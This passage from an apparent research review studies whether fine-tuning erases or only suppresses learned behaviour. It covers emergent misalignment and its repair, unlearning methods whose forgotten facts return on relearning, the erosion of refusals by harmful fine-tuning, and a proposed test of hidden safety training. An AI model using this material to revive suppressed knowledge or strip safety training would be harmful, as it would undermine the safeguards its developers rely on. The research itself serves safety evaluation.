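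Rao's team doesn't explain how length produced these effects, but a few explanations are plausible. A longer answer contains more tokens, so 40 long answers provide more training than 40 short ones. Long answers also leave more room for caveats, which could make a judge rate them as safer. Or the model may have learned to give bad advice in a short, blunt style, and training on long answers may have moved it back to a style in which it had always behaved well. If so, the safe content of the answers would hardly matter.

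A simple control would be to fine-tune the misaligned model on long risky answers. If misalignment still fell, length alone would be enough to make the model appear re-aligned, but if it stayed high, the safe content must matter. The same control would be useful in Wang's experiment with health advice, since that repair changed the training data from code to prose as well as from bad to good. The secure-code repair is better evidence that re-alignment can take little training, because good and bad programs for the same request have similar formats.

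Rao and colleagues also looked for a sign of misalignment in the weights. Earlier work had found that the path of a rank-1 adapter turned sharply at about the time misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues saw a similar turn at step 200 of the first risky phase, but it didn't coincide with the rise in misaligned answers or recur in later phases. The path's direction kept fluctuating whether the model was getting better or worse. They tested only one model and one dataset, but the result gives no support for replacing behavioural tests with a measurement of the adapter's path.

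Style could distort the re-alignment cost of refusals in the same way, since refusals are usually much shorter than helpful answers and many open with the same few words. Experimenters can check for this by adding harmless examples with equally short answers to the repair data, and by running a control repair on answers that have the same lengths and openings as the refusals but don't refuse.

### When the repair suppresses the bad behaviour

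A few good examples may only suppress the bad behaviour of an emergently misaligned model, just as fine-tuning may only suppress refusals rather than erase them. The misaligned answers that returned when the model was given a coding instruction suggest this, as does the toxic persona feature, which stayed above its original level after training on health advice.

Preventing misalignment is similarly difficult. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that penalises the internal features behind emergent misalignment while the model trains on bad data. It works well for one epoch, but with longer training the misalignment gradually returns, even under a strong penalty. The paper suggests that the model learns to produce the same behaviour in other ways. Suppressing the main features therefore doesn't guarantee that the behaviour is gone.

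Researchers could help settle whether bad behaviour survives a repair by measuring its savings, meaning how many fewer bad examples it takes to misalign a repaired model than a matched model that was never misaligned. Huang and colleagues found that repaired models relapse faster, which suggests that some of the bad behaviour can survive.

Rao's two cycles already contain most of this experiment. In both, a phase of training on risky answers directly follows one on safe answers. That risky phase is the model's first in the safe–risky–safe cycle and its second in the risky–safe–risky cycle. If the answers were of equal length and the model were tested every few steps, the difference between those two phases would show how much of the misalignment remained after the repair.

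## Testing relearning cost on models whose internal state is known

Jain and colleagues knew what their models had learned before fine-tuning, but they had to infer what remained afterward. To test whether relearning speed is good evidence of what remains, a researcher needs three models known to differ in one piece of knowledge. One has it, one never had it, and one has it but doesn't show it. The clearest test of this kind comes from machine unlearning.

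Developers could make a model forget private or dangerous data by retraining it without that data, but this costs too much for large models. Instead, they usually fine-tune the model until it stops giving the unwanted answers. It is then unclear whether fine-tuning removed the knowledge or only hid it, and the same question arises about safety training when a model stops refusing.

### Three models with known histories

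Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, invented 156 people and gave each a birth city from a list of twelve, so a guess is right about 8% of the time. There were 48 people for the models to forget, 60 for them to remember, and 48 whom no model ever learned about. Kaleem then built three kinds of model from GPT-2 Small (124 million weights) and again from Qwen3-0.6B-Base (596 million):

- The present model learned the cities of the first two groups and never unlearned any.
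- The absent model started from the same base model and trained for the same number of epochs, but only on the 60 people to remember. It is a never-taught reference for the other 48, whose cities it got right 2% to 6% of the time.
- The suppressed model began as a copy of the present model. Kaleem froze its lower layers and trained only the upper ones to stop giving the 48 cities.

Each layer of a transformer works on the output of the layer before it. The suppressed model's lower layers never changed, so for any input they produce exactly the same internal state as the present model's lower layers. Whatever they encode about the cities is still there, even if the model never names one correctly again. Kaleem froze the first 9 or 11 of GPT-2's 12 layers, and the first 21 or 27 of Qwen3's 28.

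Kaleem compared these models with models produced by three real unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the error on the facts to forget while keeping it low on the others. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the answers to forget as rejected ones and limits how strongly training lowers their probability. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's internal state towards a random direction when the model processes the facts to forget.

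All of these methods damage a model more the longer they run, so Kaleem compared models at a matched operating point, the earliest checkpoint that met three criteria. Accuracy on the forgotten people had to be at most 15%, accuracy on the remembered people at least 80% of the present model's, and perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary sentences) at most 1.2 times the present model's. Gradient difference never met all three criteria. RMU met them only on Qwen3, with extra training and by a small margin. NPO met them in two of three runs on GPT-2, but on Qwen3 two of its three runs qualified only after Kaleem relaxed the perplexity limit to 1.35 times the present model's.

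The relearning test fine-tunes a model on half of the forgotten people and measures its accuracy on the other half. As in the biography experiment by Zheng and colleagues, one person's city gives no information about another's. Fine-tuning might still help in a general way, so Kaleem also fine-tuned a copy of each model on people it had never learned about. The relearning gain is the difference:

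G(M) = A(M trained on half of the forgotten people) − A(M trained on never-taught people)

Here A is accuracy on the held-out half. This test measures how much a model recovers after a fixed amount of training, whereas re-alignment cost is the amount of training needed to reach a fixed level of recovery.

To put different measures on one scale, Kaleem calculated each model's position between two known models:

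position(M) = (d(M) − d(absent)) / (d(reference) − d(absent))

where d is the average score on a measure. A position of 0 means that the model scores like one that never learned the facts. A position of 1 means that it scores like the reference, for which Kaleem mostly used the present model.

### What each measure could detect

Kaleem's main statistic is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen forgotten person scores higher in the suppressed model than another randomly chosen forgotten person does in the absent model, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the scores separate the two models no better than chance, and 1 means they separate them perfectly.

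| Measure | AUROC, suppressed against absent |
|---|---|
| Correct answers, familiar questions | 0.52–0.55 |
| Correct answers, reworded questions | 0.51–0.58 |
| Relearning gain | 0.65–0.80 |
| Linear probe | 0.81–0.91 |
| Decoding the middle layers | 0.88–1.00 |

The relearning gain shows that the suppressed models retained the cities, even though their answers suggest they had lost them. The probes show this more clearly. With 48 people per model, an AUROC typically varies by about 0.06 by chance, so 0.65 is a modest signal and 0.80 is a strong one.

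There is no direct estimate of how much the relearning gain varies between absent models, which never learned the facts. Kaleem trained three of them from different random seeds but put only one through the relearning test. On the other measures, comparing the three with each other mostly gave results close to 0.5.

Output probabilities were more informative than the answers. On GPT-2, the absent model gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9, while the suppressed and NPO models gave it between −28 and −46. There is no reason to expect a model that never learned where someone was born to rank the right city below the others, so a probability this low is a sign of active suppression. But some of the drop comes from general damage, because NPO also lowered the probability of the correct city for people the model had never learned about.

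Harmful fine-tuning might likewise make a model less likely to refuse than one that never learned to refuse. Part of the re-alignment cost would then come from raising the probability of refusal back to that level.

### Where probes and relearning disagree

The probes and the relearning test led to opposite conclusions about the real unlearning methods. These are the results for Qwen3, where a position of 1 stands for the present model.

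| Model | Probe position | Relearning position | Relearning AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.01–0.11 | 0.70–0.84 | 0.58–0.61 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 3.2 | 0.82 |
| Suppressed | 0.78–1.00 | 1.3–3.2 | 0.65–0.80 (both base models) |

The probes recovered no more information about the forgotten cities from the NPO and RMU models than from a model that had never learned them. Yet both models relearned the cities better than that model learned them. The RMU model even had a larger relearning gain than the present model, which had never forgotten anything.

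That last result probably occurs because the present model already answers nearly every question correctly and has almost no accuracy left to gain, while a model at 15% has plenty. Dividing by the small difference between the present and absent models inflates every position. A position of 3.2 therefore doesn't mean the RMU model knows three times as much, and Kaleem warns that the scale is unstable where those two models barely differ.

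The evidence that knowledge survived NPO is also weaker than the positions suggest. An AUROC of 0.58 to 0.61 is less than two standard errors above 0.5, and the three runs aren't independent evidence because Kaleem compared them all with the same absent model. The two NPO runs on GPT-2 scored 0.61 and 0.69. RMU's 0.82 is much harder to attribute to chance, although it comes from a single run.

Kaleem suggests that an unlearned model's weights may stay close to those that encoded the facts, even when a linear probe can no longer read the facts from its internal state. Gradient descent would then need to change the weights only slightly to restore them. For RMU there is a simpler explanation. Kaleem's version trained only parts of layers 18 to 20, so everything below them is identical to the present model, as in a suppressed model. The reported probes read the state above those layers, but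 decoding the middle layers found a partial trace of the cities in the RMU model (AUROC 0.76). Failing to find the facts with a probe at one depth therefore doesn't rule out that they survive at another.

Other work suggests that freezing the lower layers imitates some unlearning fairly well. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on facts about invented authors, then trained them to answer "I don't know". The unlearning left the early layers largely intact and mainly changed the later ones. The researchers then compared each model's internal states before and after unlearning to compute a single direction. Adding it to the internal states recovered 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. One direction can hardly contain the answers to dozens of questions, so most of the recovered knowledge must still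 have been in the weights.

Kaleem's test has limits. The models are tiny by current standards, every fact is a single word, and freezing the lower layers is only one way to hide knowledge. NPO, for example, lowered the probability of the right answer throughout the upper half of both networks.

The test also showed that how far a model's internal states move is poor evidence of what the model has lost. An earlier version of the study treated a change as specific to the forgotten facts if the internal states moved at least 1.5 times as far on those facts as on control facts. On GPT-2, this rule rejected a mathematical procedure that deletes all linear information about the cities, and on Qwen3 it accepted a model in which the facts were only suppressed. These results are a reason for caution about the drift of refusal directions too.

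### Memory of an item or general ease of learning

Kaleem's test never trains on the facts it measures. Many other relearning tests do, and a model may then relearn those facts quickly because it is used to the names, the format or the type of question. Zhou's control included the same names but never the fact, which accounts for familiarity with the names. To check whether practice with the question also matters, Zhou added a third training history that gave a wrong answer, such as "queltrium" instead of "zoridium" for Myrorak's element. Across the runs, each of the 192 facts had each of the three histories once.

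If practice at answering questions about Myrorak's element made relearning faster, the wrong-answer history should have gained more than the control. On average it gained 0.002 nats less (nats are units of log-odds here), which is practically no difference. In the main experiment, the history that had included the correct fact gained 0.177 nats more than the control, and the advantage was clearly above zero in all three runs. Zhou points out that the wrong answer may have interfered with relearning, which could have cancelled a benefit from practice.

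The saving hardly depended on how much the model seemed to have forgotten. It stayed between 0.18 and 0.21 nats from step 50 to step 250 of the training on other material, while the model's remaining lead on the old facts shrank and then partly returned. If the same held for refusals, two models with very different attack success rates could have kept about the same amount of their safety training.

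Zhou also failed to find a point before relearning where models with different histories behaved alike, because the threshold for equivalence was too strict. Zhou had decided in advance to count two models as equivalent if the distance between their answer distributions was below 0.03, but models with the same history and different random seeds were already about 0.040 apart. An experimenter who wants to match an eroded model to a never-taught one should first measure how much two never-taught models differ.

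### How shared sentence patterns drive relearning

Unlearned facts can also return when a model trains on harmless data that don't contain them. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that sentence patterns shared by the harmless and unlearned data matter more than a shared topic, the explanation many researchers give.

They used a version of Llama 2 7B that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and made it unlearn ten of the authors. They then tried to bring back the ten authors' full names with two kinds of harmless data. One set had the same topic. It asked other questions about the ten authors, such as where they were born, and its text even contained their names. The other had the same form. It asked for the full names of different authors. Yoon and colleagues measured similarity of form by counting the single-character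 edits needed to turn one text into the other:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer text

The same-form set scored 0.45 against the forgotten questions, and the same-topic set scored 0.23. In one comparison, 23 steps on the same-form set brought back 80% of the forgotten names, although the set contained none of them. The same-topic set brought back none, even after 47 steps.

Their explanation is that unlearning had mostly suppressed the standard wording of the answers. All the answers follow a pattern like "The full name of the author born in … is", and training against them suppressed this shared wording more than it did the names. When the experimenters supplied the wording, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time. When they rephrased the questions in many ways before unlearning, that figure fell to 30% after 25 unlearning steps and to zero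 with further steps.

Training models to decline was especially easy to reverse. Models trained to say "I don't know", or trained through DPO to prefer such answers, stopped giving the names sooner than those trained with unlearning methods. They then recovered nearly all of the names within a few steps of training on the same-form data.

### Why this matters for refusals

Refusals are even more formulaic than those answers. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason, and 72% of them were identical. Two Llama 3.1 models also had one dominant sentence each, though newer models vary their refusals more. Refusals in training data can be formulaic too. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) describes a safety dataset that takes every refusal from a list of 20 fixed sentences, a number chosen to add variety.

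If fine-tuning mainly makes the standard refusal opening less probable, a few examples with that opening could restore it for every kind of request. This would be real suppression and real recovery, but the cost would depend on how closely the repair examples resemble the model's old refusals. An experimenter who repaired one model with its own refusals and another with unfamiliar wording couldn't compare the results. (The refusals by other models that worked for Zhang and colleagues may have followed much the same formula.)

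The larger problem is that a refusal contains nothing like the forgotten name. When Yoon's model completed the standard wording with the right name, the name showed that more than the wording had survived. A refusal is almost entirely standard wording, which any model can learn. Only the choice of which requests to refuse could reveal old safety training, so a relearning test has to measure that choice.

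One way to reduce the effect of refusal wording is to repair the model with examples that leave it out. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split safety answers into a refusal statement ("I'm sorry, but I cannot…") and the reason for refusing, then trained base models on the reasons alone. These models complied with 0% to 4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, about as few as models trained on complete refusals. They also helped with 65% to 75% of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, compared with 37% to 49% after training on complete refusals. Even a meaningless opening reduced helpfulness. When every safety answer in a Llama model's training data began with "Thank you for asking!", the share of these harmless requests it helped with fell from 71% to 44%.

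An experimenter could train an eroded model and a never-taught one on these reasons-only answers. If the eroded model started using its old phrase "I'm sorry, but" again and the never-taught model didn't use it, some trace of the old training must have remained in the eroded model.

### How many examples teach refusal from nothing

The best-known early figures come from Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. Without safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. With 2,000, the model responded with a refusal or a lecture to more than half of a set of harmless questions that sounded dangerous.

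More recent base models seem to need fewer examples. Kim and Kim trained four base models released in 2024 on 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones, after which the models complied with 0% to 5% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. They also tested the models without changing any weights, by putting five sample answers in the prompt. When two of the five were about safety, Llama 3.1 complied with 4% to 6% of the requests and Mistral with none.

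None of these figures measures the re-alignment cost of a model that was never taught safety. Bianchi's training took about 640 steps with 500 safety examples, and Kim and Kim's took about 200 steps, but most of those steps taught the models to follow instructions, as in An and colleagues' experiment. A proper measurement would start with a model that already follows instructions and never refuses, such as Bianchi's LLaMA trained without safety examples, and train it on refusals until it reached a fixed threshold. The result with two sample answers suggests that this cost could be very small.

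### Why a never-taught reference is hard to build

A base model's pretraining data may have included refusals, and the model already has a refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues conclude that safety training repurposes this direction instead of creating one.

The first words of a base model's answer can determine whether it refuses. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* that the base version of Olmo-3-7B gave harmful responses to 42.4% of unsafe requests when its answer began with "Okay" and a comma. When the answer began with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay", it did so for only 0.2%, because it first reasoned about the request. When the answer began with "I'm sorry", the model refused harmful and harmless requests alike, and its internal states moved closer to those produced by refusals in its training data. A base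 model's refusal rate before any safety training is therefore hard to establish, since it can depend on the punctuation at the start of the answer.

Some developers now deliberately include refusals in pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turns harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds reflections on safety to the pretraining text. On one set of harmful prompts, its base models had attack success rates of 1% and 3% before any fine-tuning, compared with 10% for an ordinary base model.

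Removing refusals from only the last part of pretraining may not produce a model that never learned to refuse. The Olmo study replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout ten billion tokens of late pretraining data and trained the model again. "Chicken" became a cue for careful reasoning, but the original "Okay" still worked when the experimenters supplied it, probably because the model had learned that association earlier. Producing a model that never learned to refuse would require filtering its training text from the start, which is affordable only for small models.

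For most purposes, the right reference is a model with ordinary pretraining and no safety training. Its pretraining data contains refusals, as does the eroded model's, so comparing the two isolates what safety training added. But if the reference learns to refuse almost at once, the test can't detect safety training that survived in the eroded model.

### A calibrated test for refusals

Kaleem's design can carry over to safety, with the following changes:

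1. Build an intact model by training a base model on helpful answers and safety examples.
2. Build the never-taught reference from the same base model, with the same helpful answers in the same order. Replace each safety example with a harmless one of similar length. Search the helpful answers for stray refusals too, because, as Bianchi and colleagues note, models trained on saved ChatGPT conversations inherit some of its refusals. Train several references with different seeds.
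3. Build the suppressed model by freezing every weight of the intact model and training a removable adapter on compliant answers, until the model refuses as rarely as the reference does.
4. Check that the suppressed model and the reference also match in general ability, within the range that separates two references.
5. Repair both with the same mixture of refusals and helpful answers, leaving out some kinds of harm. Count the steps to a fixed threshold.

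Adapters suit refusals better than frozen lower layers do. If a model's upper layers produce its refusals, freezing the lower ones may preserve only its ability to recognise harm, which the reference also has. The experimenter can delete an adapter and confirm that every refusal comes back. The intact model also helps check the measurements. For example, one of Kaleem's present models at first scored only 38% on facts it had learned perfectly, because the test fed it the questions incorrectly.

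If the suppressed model doesn't recover in clearly fewer steps than every reference, re-alignment cost can't detect suppression under that recipe, and there is no point in applying it to models whose state is unknown. If it does, the two costs give a scale for other eroded models. Suppose that the references need 80 steps and the suppressed model needs 10. A model that needs 24 steps after harmless fine-tuning has a position of (80 − 24) / (80 − 10) = 0.8, much closer to suppression than to never having learned. (These numbers are invented.)

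A stricter version would teach a refusal policy that the model could not have learned from pretraining text. The experimenter could list forty harmless topics, choose twenty at random, and train the intact model to refuse questions about those twenty and answer the rest. For example, beekeeping might be forbidden and pottery allowed. After erosion, the repair would cover ten forbidden and ten allowed topics, and the test would use the other twenty. The repair data would not indicate which of those are forbidden, so a model never taught the policy should refuse both kinds equally often, however quickly it learns to refuse. If an eroded model refused mainly the forbidden ones, that pattern could only come from its original training. One weakness is that a model may store an arbitrary list much as it stores facts, while real safety training may leave a different kind of trace.

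### Combining cost, probes and generalisation

Probes and relearning can disagree, so an experimenter needs both, along with a test on kinds of harm that the repair didn't cover. In this table, a relearning cost is low if it is clearly below that of every never-taught reference, and high otherwise. The probe is used to predict which requests the intact model would refuse, rather than which are harmful, because nearly any model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Generalisation is broad if the repaired model refuses more requests involving the uncovered kinds of harm than the repaired references do, without refusing more harmless requests.

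| Relearning cost | Probe, compared with references | Generalisation | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Better | Broad | Fine-tuning suppressed the refusals, and the old safety training largely survived. |
| Low | Better | Narrow | Part of the old training survived, but the repair restored refusals only for requests like its own examples. |
| Low | No better | Broad | The old training survived in a form or at a depth that the probe missed, as may have happened with RMU. |
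| Low | No better | Narrow | The model probably regained a familiar refusal formula, which is weak evidence that the old policy survived. |
| High | Better | Broad | The refusals were suppressed, but this recipe is slow to undo it. Other learning rates may give a lower cost. |
| High | Better | Narrow | The model still has information about what to refuse, but its link to refusing is probably gone. |
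| High | No better | Broad | The results conflict. Strong suppression could explain them, and so could too few references. |
| High | No better | Narrow | Fine-tuning removed the old safety training, as far as these tests can detect. |
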